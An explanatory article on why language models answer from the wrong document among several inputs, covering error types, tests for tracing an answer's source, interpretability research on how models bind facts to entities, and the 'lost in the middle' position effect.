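# When AI models lose track of which input a request is about

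## What does it mean for a model to answer about the wrong input?

People often give a large language model several inputs at once, such as two contracts, a chain of emails, or ten web pages fetched by software, and then ask a question about only one of them. Sometimes the model answers from a different one. For example, it may correctly copy a figure from one contract when the user asked about the other.

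A model's context is everything it can read when it produces an answer. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the context to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. Developers measure context in tokens, the units of text or image data that a model processes. A token is often a word or part of a word, but the count depends heavily on the language. In an example from IBM's *What is a context window?*, a Telugu translation took over seven times as many tokens as the English original, despite having fewer characters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 accept a million tokens, according to the company's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, enough for a hundred contracts of 10,000 tokens each.

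A model uses its context through attention, an operation that pulls in information from earlier tokens while the model processes a later one. Those earlier tokens can be in a different document, because two contracts in the same context are usually two stretches of one long sequence. The model therefore has to keep track of which contract each clause belongs to, and researchers call the internal link that does this "binding".

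For example, a user who rents two flats might upload both leases and ask how much notice lease A requires. Lease A requires 30 days and lease B requires 90. Each lease is a source, one of the separate inputs the model has received. Lease A is the referent, the document the request is about. Lease B is a distractor because it resembles lease A, probably including in the heading of its notice clause, but is not the lease the user asked about.

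The resemblance seems to matter, but only slightly in the one test that isolates it. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) took 270 questions, each answerable from one long document, and surrounded that document with either look-alikes on the same topic or unrelated documents of similar length. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini got 76.3% right from the correct document alone, 74.8% with four unrelated documents added, and 70.7% with four look-alikes. The other two models did not show this pattern as clearly, and Google's gemini-3.5-flash was slightly more accurate with four look-alikes than with four unrelated documents. The look-alikes in this test also did not have to contain a rival answer, whereas lease B always does. And we can't tell from a drop in accuracy what the extra wrong answers were.

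### Sorting the wrong answers

If the model answers "90 days", it has given a wrong-source answer, which is true of one of the inputs but not of the one the user asked about. "Between 30 and 90 days" is a blended answer, which joins details from both leases as if they came from one. "60 days" is in neither lease. The model may have invented the figure, or it may have recalled a customary notice period from training and given that instead of the one in the document.

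Blends can read more smoothly than the lease example suggests. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gave models Wikipedia passages about different people who share a name. One question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. There were two Senator Grundys, Felix (1829 to 1838) and Joseph (1929 to 1930). Llama2-7b, a small open model from 2023, gave the correct dates but attributed them all to a single senator, who it said served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

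Instructions can't easily stop a model from drawing on what it learned in training. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models did worse when a supplied text contradicted what they had learned, even on tasks that required only the text. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts reviewed a system that answers questions about scholarly papers and saw it fill gaps from training despite explicit instructions to stay within the papers.

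*Demystifying Funding* (2026) used a model to extract details from UK research funding calls and examined all 60 errors from its best set-up. In 47 of them, the model returned a value where it should have returned none. Seventeen of those values were correct for a different field, such as the total funding pot in place of the maximum award. The other 30 appeared nowhere in the document. Those 17 errors were confusions between fields of one document, so they provide little evidence of how often models confuse two documents, but errors involving two documents can be sorted the same way.

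Researchers have several names for these errors. *VoxMem* (2026), a test of memory for spoken conversations, uses "binding" for errors that attach real content to the wrong speaker or session, and has a separate class for answers that no session supports. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-source conflation" for crediting a claim to the wrong source.

These failures differ from retrieval failures, in which the model never receives the right document. For example, the software may have fetched lease B but not lease A. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reporting and traced over 70% of the errors to searches that returned the wrong source or nothing relevant. When a chatbot did retrieve a correct source, it usually extracted the correct answer.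 The user sees the same wrong figure in both cases, so anyone diagnosing the error has to know what was in the model's context.

### Telling them apart

The cheapest test is to compare the wrong answer with the values in the other sources. Ninety matches lease B, and sixty matches nothing.

Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, applied this test to Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, whose income limits differ from state to state. Feng supplied no documents, so the models answered from training, but the same reasoning applies. Feng asked each of 153 questions twice and counted a wrong answer only if the model gave the same one both times, which screens out one-off guesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current limit on 25 questions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 10. Counting every match with another state would have raised those totals to 47 and 37,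 but many of the wrong figures also matched the right state's own records. Claude's answer for Oklahoma parents, 41% of the federal poverty level, is Iowa's current limit and also Oklahoma's from 2018. Similarly, if lease A had a 90-day clause before an amendment, an answer of "90 days" could come from lease B or from the old version of lease A.

Feng's *GT-FENG* (2026) gives a short proof that a method cannot always identify which source a model used if it works only from the question, the answer and the list of known values. When two sources hold the same value, the answer looks the same whichever one the model used, so the method must return the same verdict in both cases. If that verdict names a single source, it is wrong in one of them.

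An experimenter can still check whether many answers match more often than chance would predict, by shuffling the answers among the questions and counting the matches again. Among Claude's consistent wrong answers, 77.4% matched some record of the state in the question, compared with 19.0% after shuffling. So most of those matches were not luck, even though Feng could not trace each one.

To learn more about a single answer, the experimenter has to change the input. If removing lease B and asking again changes the answer from "90 days" to "30 days", the presence of lease B made the difference. If the model still answers 90, the figure came from somewhere else, most likely training. *ContextCite* (2024) includes a finer version of this test, which measures how far the probability of the original response falls when each source is left out. That takes one run per source, so a hundred sources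 need a hundred runs. The method that *ContextCite* proposes matched or beat it with 32 runs, each leaving out some of the sources.

Editing a source can reveal more about whether a model used it than deleting it can. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact throughout the supplied passages with a false one and asked the question again. The model's answer came from the passages if it gave the false value and from memory if it gave the original. Across six open models of up to about 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. Removing passages one at a time distinguished memory from reading only weakly, with scores of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

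The size of the edit also matters. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved a date by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. An experimenter with two leases should therefore change 90 to something like 75 rather than 900.

If everything works cleanly, the lease tests come out like this:

| Answer about lease A | Kind | With lease B removed | With lease B edited to 75 days |
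|---|---|---|---|
| "90 days" | wrong source | 30 days | 75 days |
| "30 to 90 days" | blend | 30 days | 30 to 75 days |
| "60 days" | invented | no fixed pattern | no fixed pattern |
| "60 days" | recalled from training | 60 days | 60 days |

The last two rows are the hardest to tell apart in practice. Asking again without the lease helps, since a recalled figure should still appear. Asking several times also helps, since an invented figure may change. But some models keep returning the same unfounded default. In Feng's Medicaid data, 72.6% of the answers from Google's Gemma 4 31B were the same figure, and 3% of its answers were right.

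Swapping the order of the leases tests whether the answer depends on their position. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) ran the full design on 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web page that supports the true answer and one that contradicts it. Six small open models answered with no page, with each page alone, and with both pages in each order. Reversing the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model.

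The health pages contradict each other about a single fact, and the question names neither page. The leases do not conflict, since each is true of its own flat, and the model only has to use the right one. Giving the same answer in both orders does not show that a model has done so. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, are generally less sensitive to order, but such a model could still pick lease B both times.

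### What a blind pick would score

With k equally plausible sources, a random guess is right 1/k of the time, which is half the time with two leases and a tenth of the time with ten. A model that scores 50% on questions about two leases has therefore shown no ability to tell them apart.

The same reasoning gives a rough correction for scores above chance. Suppose the model finds the right lease in a share p of cases and picks blindly among the k leases in the rest. Its accuracy is then a = p + (1 − p)/k, so p = (a − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k). With two leases and 80% accuracy, p is 0.6, which means the model picked blindly in four cases out of ten and chose lease A in half of those. With ten leases, the same accuracy gives a p of about 0.78. The formula assumes every answer comes from one of the sources and the blind picks have no pattern. A model that always uses the first document would score 100%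 if the experimenter always put lease A first, so careful tests vary the placement.

Feng applies 1/k to the experimenter's task of tracing a wrong answer to its source. If k sources hold the value in that answer, naming one at random is right 1/k of the time, provided the true source is among them. To check this against known origins, Feng planted a reference entry with another state's limit in front of each question and looked at the answers that repeated it. A random choice among the states with that limit would have named the planted one 59% of the time. When Feng turned the Medicaid questions into yes/no questions, every consistent wrong answer matched more than one source, typically around fifty. A test therefore works better when each source has its own distinctive value, such as a notice period of 30 days in one lease and 90 in another. A clause that either allows pets or does not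 works poorly, because a wrong "no" looks the same whether it came from lease B, from training or from no source at all.

### Requests that the input settles, and requests that it does not

So far the request has identified one lease. It can do this by name ("under lease A"), by a detail ("for the flat on Mill Street", if only lease A has that address), or through context ("my lease", if the user mentioned two messages earlier that the other flat is already empty and its lease is over). These requests are resolvable because the input shows which lease the user means, though the model may have to combine two pieces of text to work it out. If the model picks the wrong lease, the error is the model's.

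A request is ambiguous if it fits more than one candidate input even after the model has read everything available. For example, a user might upload leases for two flats, one with a notice period of 30 days and the other with 90, and ask only, "How long is my notice period?" Either answer would be a guess, even if it matched the flat the user had in mind. A test that accepts only one of them will count lucky guesses as correct and unlucky ones as confusion.

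The documents can also lack the information needed to tell them apart. *CORG* (2025) distinguishes texts that share a name but have different descriptors, like two seasons of the same television series, from texts that share a name where only one has a descriptor. If lease B is missing the page with the address, even a carefully worded request about "the Mill Street lease" may be harder to match to the right lease than it looks.

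When a request is resolvable, the model should answer from the input it refers to. When a request is ambiguous, Lee and colleagues count an answer as complete if it gives every valid answer and names what each one belongs to, as in "30 days under lease A, 90 days under lease B". They regard merged answers as the most problematic kind. They also accept that when one candidate is much more likely, answering for that one can be more useful than declining to answer. The model could also ask the user which lease they mean.

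### Why the error is hard to catch

A notice period of "90 days" is plausible, and the model can quote the clause word for word and give the right page number. A user who checks will find the sentence on the cited page of lease B, so confirming that the quotation exists does not expose the error. The same check would expose an invented "60 days".

Automatic checkers can miss the same error if they pool the sources. Alvarez and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a patient's chart for the finding that the drug empagliflozin reduced a mortality endpoint. That finding is in a trial abstract, not the chart. A checker that searches the chart and the abstract together can mark the claim as supported.

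Citations also do little to help a reader spot a figure that came from training. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of the claims recalled from memory carried a citation, about the same rate as for claims taken from the passages. A standard automatic test of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart.

Checking that the quoted document is the one in the request would expose "90 days", but this is harder to automate than it sounds. Alvarez and colleagues built a checker that keeps the sources separate. On a benchmark with many similar candidates, it identified the correct source for 50% of claims, and for 39% when the rival was another patient's chart on the same topic. When the model is an agent that acts through tools such as email, the check has to happen before the model sends the notice to the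 wrong landlord.

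## How does a language model keep track of which fact belongs to which thing?

Leases are too long to trace word by word, so researchers study binding with short examples like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" People and most current models can answer this easily. Both names belong to people who love a food, and nothing in the word "Ann" connects it to pie, so the model has to store that connection as it reads and retrieve it when it reaches the question.

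For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called an activation. It revises this list over a series of layers, using attention at each one to bring in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. When the model processes "pie", it can use information from "Ann", but it can't add information about pie to the activation for "Ann". The model predicts its answer from the activation of the last token in the prompt, so it has to bring the right name into that activation.

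### Labels that link a person to a food

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, called a binding ID. Pete and jam would share one ID, and Ann and pie another. To answer the question, the model would read the ID on "pie" and look for the person with the same ID. The ID contains nothing about people or food, so in principle the same IDs could link flats to notice periods.

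They tested this by swapping activations, a method that later papers call an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies the activations of chosen tokens from one run into the other, and sees how the answer changes. If the answer changes predictably, those activations hold information the model uses.

Researchers gave LLaMA-30b, an open model from 2023, passages that placed two people in the capitals of two countries, for example Alice in France's and Bob in Thailand's, and asked which city one of them lives in. When they replaced the activation of "France" with that of a country from another passage, the model answered that Alice lived in the new country's capital and still placed Bob in Bangkok. They also altered the model's position signals as if the two countries had swapped places in the text, and the answers hardly changed. So the link between Alice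 and France was part of the activations themselves and did not depend on the position of "France" in the text when the question was asked.

The most direct test swapped only the IDs. Feng and Steinhardt assumed that an activation is a sum, f(a) + b(k), where f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the ID of pair k. Subtracting the average activation of countries in the first pair from the average in the second cancels out the countries and leaves b(2) − b(1). They added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. The model then gave Bob's city for Alice and Alice's city for Bob, and accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's IDs had the same effect. Swapping the IDs of both the countries and the people made the pairs match again and restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

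IDs can also fail if they are too similar. When Feng and Steinhardt gave the two pairs IDs that were close together, accuracy dropped to around 50%, the same as guessing between the two cities. IDs that were further apart worked, including artificial ones made by combining real IDs.

These IDs seem fairly general. IDs estimated from sentences about who likes which fruit gave 80% accuracy on three-person versions of the capitals task, compared with 88% for IDs estimated from the task itself and 33% by chance. All the sufficiently large models that Feng and Steinhardt tested in two open families used such IDs. In a multiple-choice task, however, the model they tested tied each option directly to its letter instead of using a shared ID.

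### How the question finds the answer

Labels only help if the model can use them to find the right fact when it reaches the question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval mechanism, called a lookback, that works somewhat like a cloakroom. The attendant pins one half of a numbered ticket to a coat and the owner keeps the other half. The coat is the payload, the half pinned to it is the address, and the owner's half is the pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward. This suits a model that reads a text before the question, because it can label anything that might be useful and fetch it later.

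They studied how models, mainly Llama-3-70B, process short stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink, and found two lookbacks in a row. With Ann and Pete, the first lookback would match "pie" in the question to "pie" in the text and return a label meaning "the second one". The second lookback would use that label to fetch the word "Ann".

An interchange intervention revealed the intermediate label. In one story, the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, which was the right answer. In the other story, the right answer was tea, the first drink. When the experimenters copied the last token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The copied activation meant something like "the first drink", and the model looked up the first drink in the story it was reading. Beyond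 layer 56, the same copy produced "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the model had already retrieved the word.

The beer answer looks a lot like a wrong-source answer. When the label is wrong, the final lookup still works, but it returns a real value that belongs to something else. That could explain why a wrong notice period is as fluent and as accurately quoted as a right one, although here the experimenters inserted the wrong label deliberately.

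### Three ways to find Ann

Much of this evidence came from texts with only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 and found that order alone could no longer explain the answers. They describe three mechanisms, which would handle the pie question like this:

- The positional mechanism uses order. "Pie" is in the second clause, so the model returns the person in the second clause.
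- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. The model looks for the clause that contains "pie" and returns the person in it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. While reading, the model attaches to "pie" a pointer that leads back to "Ann". The question picks up the pointer and follows it.

"Positional" here means the order of the clauses, first or second, not a token's exact position. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's position test because the model can store "second" in an activation as it reads, and the label remains if someone later changes the token's apparent position.

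The model needs the reflexive mechanism because a token can't attend to tokens that come after it. For "What does Ann love?", the answer token "pie" comes after "Ann" and can carry a copy of her name, so a question about Ann can match it directly. For "Who loves pie?", the answer token "Ann" comes before "pie" and can't carry any trace of it, so the model needs a pointer to "Ann" stored on "pie" instead.

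### Setting the mechanisms against each other

In an ordinary question all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so the answer does not show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of inputs that make them disagree:

| Place | Original input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
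| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

The experimenters run the model on the second input and save the activation of its last token, just before the layer where the model fetches the answer. They put this activation into the run on the original input and let the model finish. The model still looks things up in the original list, but its last token now carries the search instructions for a question about Ann in the other list.

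If the instruction is "the second place", the model answers "jam", because Joe and jam are second in the original. If it is "whatever belongs to Ann", the model answers "ale". If it is a pointer to "pie", the model finds pie in Pete's clause and answers "pie". If the copied activation has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

The model might also have answered "pie" because it had already selected that word before the activation was copied. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second input so that its answer was "cod", a word that does not occur in the original input. When they copied the activation at the same layer, the model did not answer "cod", but when they copied it one layer later, it did. So the activation at the earlier layer held a pointer, which failed because the original input did not contain "cod".

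### What happens with twenty groups

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran this experiment on nine open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. Two did all ten tasks, including ones about lab experiments, sports events and a small computer program.

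The most detailed results are for Gemma-2-2b, the smallest model, with 20 groups of three items each. When the copied activation pointed to the first or last group, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer. For groups in the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others, with the reflexive mechanism dominating when the answer came first in its clause and the lexical mechanism when it came last.

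Some answers matched none of the three predictions, and these clustered around the group that the positional mechanism pointed to. If it pointed to the tenth group, the model was more likely to name something from the ninth or eleventh than from the third. The order label seems to become less precise in the middle of a long list. When the experimenters tried to read a group's place from the activations, the first and last groups were easy to tell apart, but the middle ones overlapped. The overlap increased as the list grew. This resembles what Feng and Steinhardt saw when they moved two IDs close together.

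The blur seems to come more from the number of groups than from the length of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler until they were as long as the 20-group list, and the results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists. The blur may also be weaker in larger models, since the positional mechanism got stronger with size in the Qwen family.

These results don't show that the models get most middle questions wrong, because the neighbouring-group answers appeared after the experimenters had made the mechanisms point to different answers. When they made the positional mechanism point to the same answer as whichever of the other two mattered more, Gemma consistently gave that answer. In a separate experiment on how information moves between tokens, Gemma's accuracy was 98% before they intervened.

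### Adding the three signals together

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula to predict how likely the model is to answer from each group. In simplified notation, the score of group i is

score(i) = a · bell(i − P) + b · [i = L] + c · [i = R]

P, L and R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The bell curve peaks at P, and its width depends on P. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights a, b and c come from fitting the formula to data, and b and c can vary with the group.

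In the four-pair example, P is 2, L is 1 and R is 3. Jam gets the top of the bell curve. Ale and pie are each one place away from jam, so both get a little from the curve, and ale also gets the lexical weight b while pie gets c. Tea is two places away and gets only the tail of the curve. In an ordinary question, P, L and R are all the same group, so all three terms add to the right answer's score, which is usually much higher than the others.

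They fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2b's answers on the music task, with 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of P, L and R. The probabilities it predicted were on average 95% similar to the model's, which does not mean that it predicted 95% of individual answers. A version that used only exact position scored 44%, slightly worse than the 50% from giving every group the same probability. A version with all three mechanisms but an exact position instead of the bell curve scored about 85%, so the formula needs the blur to match the model this closely.

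How much the lexical and reflexive terms matter depends on where the answer falls in its clause. Without the lexical term, agreement was 94% when the answer came first and 75% when it came last. Without the reflexive term, agreement was 69% when the answer came first and 92% when it came last. The formula did about as well on a sports task and on Qwen2.5-7B, with agreement between 92% and 95%.

### Longer and messier text

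Real documents don't consist of twenty matching clauses in a row, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues made their inputs a little more like real documents by inserting filler sentences between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. They chose sentences that gave the model nothing new to track, such as remarks that something is a known fact. They also tried 12 different wordings for the clauses in two of the tasks, and the pattern did not change.

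Moderate filler changed the results on Gemma-2-2b little. With more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional one gained some, even though the positional signal became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, order information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but was stronger in the second half. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this might explain why models often do worst on information in the middle of a long input.

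That explanation is plausible, but the filler test is still easy. A real lease is full of other parties, dates and sums that the model also has to bind, and a second lease repeats nearly all of the first one's wording. If the number of similar things matters more than length, 10,000 tokens of lease could be harder than 10,000 tokens of filler.

### Looking inside attention

Research from 2026 mostly supports the idea that models use several mechanisms. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the small units that each select which earlier tokens to draw on. They gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of nine objects in nine boxes and asked where one object was. In several heads, they separated a signal for the order of the boxes from a signal for the name of the object.

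They then swapped these signals between the right box and a wrong one. Swapping either signal alone moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random changes had almost no effect. In one example, the order signal also added weight to one wrong box, and the lexical signal added weight to another. A head can therefore contain small binding errors that don't show in its final choice.

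### From a list to a grid

A lease has many facts about one flat, so a single label per pair is not enough. The model also has to know that 30 days is the notice period and not the time limit for returning the deposit. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied multi-sentence texts that gave several facts about each person, such as where Sean and Jose were born and where each lives now. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B they found an arrangement like a table, with one direction for the person and another for the kind of fact. Each answer had its own cell, so Jose's current city would be in the second row and second column.

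The models used this table to answer. When Dai and colleagues shifted the activation of an answer across the table, the model's preference for that answer peaked in the correct cell and declined towards the edges. Disturbing activations along the table's two directions lowered accuracy, while doing so along random directions had little or no effect. The arrangement also persisted when they removed some facts or changed the order in which facts about later people appeared.

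Facts of similar kinds also had similar representations. If the same is true of facts in leases, a notice period and a deposit deadline would be easier to confuse than a notice period and a rule about pets. Two notice periods from different leases would share a column and differ only by row.

Of these experiments, this one used texts most like a real document, but they were synthetic, and GPT-4o-mini made the wording of some more natural. Dai and colleagues also found the signal in a standard collection of real documents, in passages that resembled their training examples. They did not test how far the table applies to ordinary human writing, and they note that models may also use other cues.

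### Does every model bind this way?

Models vary in how they mix the mechanisms. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small model from scratch to answer text questions about lists of up to eight coloured shapes. It learned to rely almost entirely on order. This worked perfectly at those lengths, but accuracy averaged 37.2% on longer lists.

They then trained the same model on pictures of the shapes, where order is a poor guide, and afterwards on a mixture of pictures and text. The training examples still never contained more than eight shapes. The model's accuracy on longer text lists now averaged 69.5%, and it had switched mainly to matching by content, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues would call the lexical mechanism. Because a picture takes up many tokens, the model might simply have got used to longer inputs. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues trained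 the text-only model with meaningless extra tokens. Its accuracy rose to 57.5%, so length explained part of the improvement but not all.

Released models showed a similar difference. On one text-only retrieval test, Qwen3-VL-8B, which can read images, scored 76.0%, and the text model it was built from scored 62.6%. The Qwen3 models with image training also found the right city for a named person about 98% of the time in a list of 400 people. This qualifies the 20-group results, because a model that matches content well can handle a very long list regardless of how well it tracks order.

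Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied where binding IDs come from. They trained small models on made-up pairs and then swapped the IDs, as Feng and Steinhardt had done. In models trained on varied data, the swap changed the answer to the one from the other pair 100% of the time. This fell to 44% when each word appeared only as a name or only as an attribute during training, and to 23% when the vocabulary had just five words. A simpler network without attention also reached 100%, so variety in the data mattered more than the design of the network.

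Li and Webb tested models on a related task, continuing a pattern of repeated words, and found that some answered correctly by relying on which words usually fill which role. When the test reversed those roles, models with a small vocabulary failed. So a good score on familiar material does not prove that a model has bound anything. For example, a model might correctly answer "30 days" for lease A only because that is a common notice period.

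### From clauses to whole documents

Suppose a user uploads ten leases and asks about the fifth by its address. If whole documents work like clauses, a model that uses the wrong lease should pick the fourth or sixth more often than the first or tenth. Adding more leases should also cause more errors than adding the same number of pages about something else.

The wording of a request should matter too. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied into the model a search for a name that was not in the list, the lexical mechanism found no match and the model fell back on its imprecise tracking of order. A request for "the Mill Street lease" gives the model words to match if the lease contains them, but a request for "the fifth lease" gives it none unless the documents are numbered.

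The step from clauses to documents is probably not this simple. In "Ann loves pie", the two things to connect are a word apart. A lease may give the address on its first page and the notice period on its ninth, with no mention of the address nearby. The model has to connect the address to the lease and the lease to the notice period. Buzeta and colleagues included a task with this structure, asking the model where the person who likes oranges lives, and it was harder than looking up a person's city directly.

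Feng and Steinhardt also saw one of their swaps fail on longer material. In one task, the attribute was a biography of about one sentence, from which the model had to infer the person's job. Replacing the activation of the biography's first token did not replace the biography, because the information was spread over many tokens. They had expected this, and it does not show that the model failed to bind the biography to the person. But if even one sentence is too spread out for this swap to work, swapping "lease A" for "lease B" would need a different method.

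The look-alike test in *MUDDLE* fits the account only loosely, and it can't show whether wrong answers tend to come from neighbouring documents.

A better test would use ten leases with different notice periods, and ask about each lease in turn while shuffling their order between runs. If the right lease isn't first or last, a random pick among the nine wrong leases would land on one of its two neighbours about 22% of the time. A much higher share of neighbours among the model's wrong answers would support the idea of a blurry order label. Shuffling is needed because people often file similar documents next to each other, so a model could otherwise pick a neighbour because of its content.

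It is just as uncertain whether these findings apply to frontier models. Most of the experiments used open models with 72 billion parameters or fewer, though Prakash and colleagues also analysed one with 405 billion. The results on training suggest that a model trained on different data could rely on a different mix of mechanisms, so size alone doesn't determine whether the findings apply. Most of the experiments also looked at the first word of an immediate answer. A model that reasons in writing first could copy out the address and the notice clause side by side, so that it no longer has to connect them across a long text, or it could copy the wrong clause and reason from that.

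Outside researchers can't swap activations in a closed model because they don't have access to its internals. They can still run the ten-lease test, which needs only the model's answers.

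## Does the position of the right passage explain the errors?

The best-known experiment on long inputs is in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were the passages without the answer that a search system rated most relevant. The researchers repeated the questions with the right passage in different positions and left everything else unchanged.

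With 20 passages, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages, it answered 56.1% correctly, slightly more than when the right passage came tenth. The scores form a U when plotted by the right passage's position. Psychologists find the same shape when people recall lists of words, and call the advantage of the first items primacy and that of the last items recency.

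The U was much shallower in some models. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 scored between 55.9% and 60.1% wherever the passage was, and the smallest Llama-2 model improved only when the passage was near the end. *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with text near the end and often did better with text in the middle than at the start.

Liu and colleagues also tried a task that required no language understanding. The input was a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the second half of one pair when given the first. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect. The long-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was at the worst position in the 300-pair list, but scored 100% when the experimenters put the requested identifier before the list as well as after it. A plausible explanation is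 that the model can only use earlier tokens, so it could use the identifier while processing the list only if the identifier came first. But repeating the question before the Wikipedia passages hardly helped.

An answer counted as correct if the right name or date appeared anywhere in it, so the curve shows where models fail but not what they answer instead.

### What the models answered instead

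Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, examined the wrong answers that Vicuna-7B, a small open model, gave on the 20-passage test when the right passage was in tenth place. They measured which passage each wrong answer most resembled, using a word-overlap score that gives extra weight to rare words. The answers strongly tended to resemble the first passage.

When Hsieh and colleagues shuffled the passages, the responses still tended to draw on whichever one was now first. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the first passage was used because the search system normally puts its most relevant result there. The errors therefore seem to be wrong-source answers caused by position, although word overlap is weaker evidence of this than removing the first passage and asking again.

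The model's attention followed a similar pattern, with passages near the start and end receiving more of it than those in the middle, both in the original order and after shuffling. Of the wrong answers, 74% most resembled a passage from the half that received more attention. But attention also depended on content, since the tenth passage received more of it when it was the right one than when it was a random one.

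Hsieh and colleagues therefore treated attention as a sum of two parts:

attention(document, place) = relevance(document) + bias(place) + noise

To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy document in each place and measured the attention it received. Subtracting the dummy's attention from that of a real document in the same place leaves the real document's relevance, plus a constant that is the same for every document. Suppose the first document receives 8 units of attention and the tenth receives 5, while the dummy receives 7 in first place and 2 in tenth. The corrected scores are 1 and 3, so the tenth document now ranks higher.

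When the right passage was in the middle of 20, raw attention ranked it in the top three 20.5% of the time, and attention corrected for position did so 68.3% of the time. The model's attention often did reflect the middle passage's relevance, but the extra attention that passages get for being near the start or end hid this.

Attention calibration rescales the model's attention to follow the corrected scores. When the right passage was in the middle, this raised accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points across two 7-billion-parameter models and two sets of questions. This is good evidence that the attention bias causes some of the errors, because changing the bias changed the answers. The method needs access to the model's internals and extra runs for every place in the list, so it is more useful as an experiment than as a product feature. It also doesn't explain where the bias comes from.

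### Where the bias might come from

Models may learn the U because their training rewards it. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle* (a different paper with the same main title), trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on two memory tests from psychology. Each list had 64 random items. In one test the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, and in the other only the last few items, between one and seven.

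Models trained only to repeat the whole list recalled it almost perfectly and tended to begin at the start. Models trained only to recall the last few items did better on items near the end. When Salvatore and colleagues trained GPT-2 on both tasks, its accuracy on the whole list became U-shaped. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but began from either end of the list. Training on a mixture of ordinary tasks can therefore produce the curve, even without long documents.

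This easily explains recency, because the second test rewards remembering the end, but primacy is harder to explain, because repeating the whole list rewards every position equally. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that primacy arose because the models read in only one direction. They trained two other kinds of network on the whole-list test. An older design that also works strictly in order showed primacy, while T5, which reads its input in both directions, did not. Liu and colleagues had seen something similar in Flan-UL2, which also reads in both directions. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with the position of the right passage, as long as the input was no longer than those it had trained on. On longer inputs, its accuracy was again lower when the right passage was in the middle.

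Another possible cause is the attention sink, a token at the start of the input that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its content. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the sinks, primacy disappeared and recall of the last few items did not change. The models also got worse at repeating the whole list, so the sinks had been helping them with that task.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) attributes more of the problem to design. It gives a mathematical model in which one-way reading puts the middle at a disadvantage before any training, and reports that the dip deepened over the first 100 training steps. The paper leaves open whether specialised training could close the gap.

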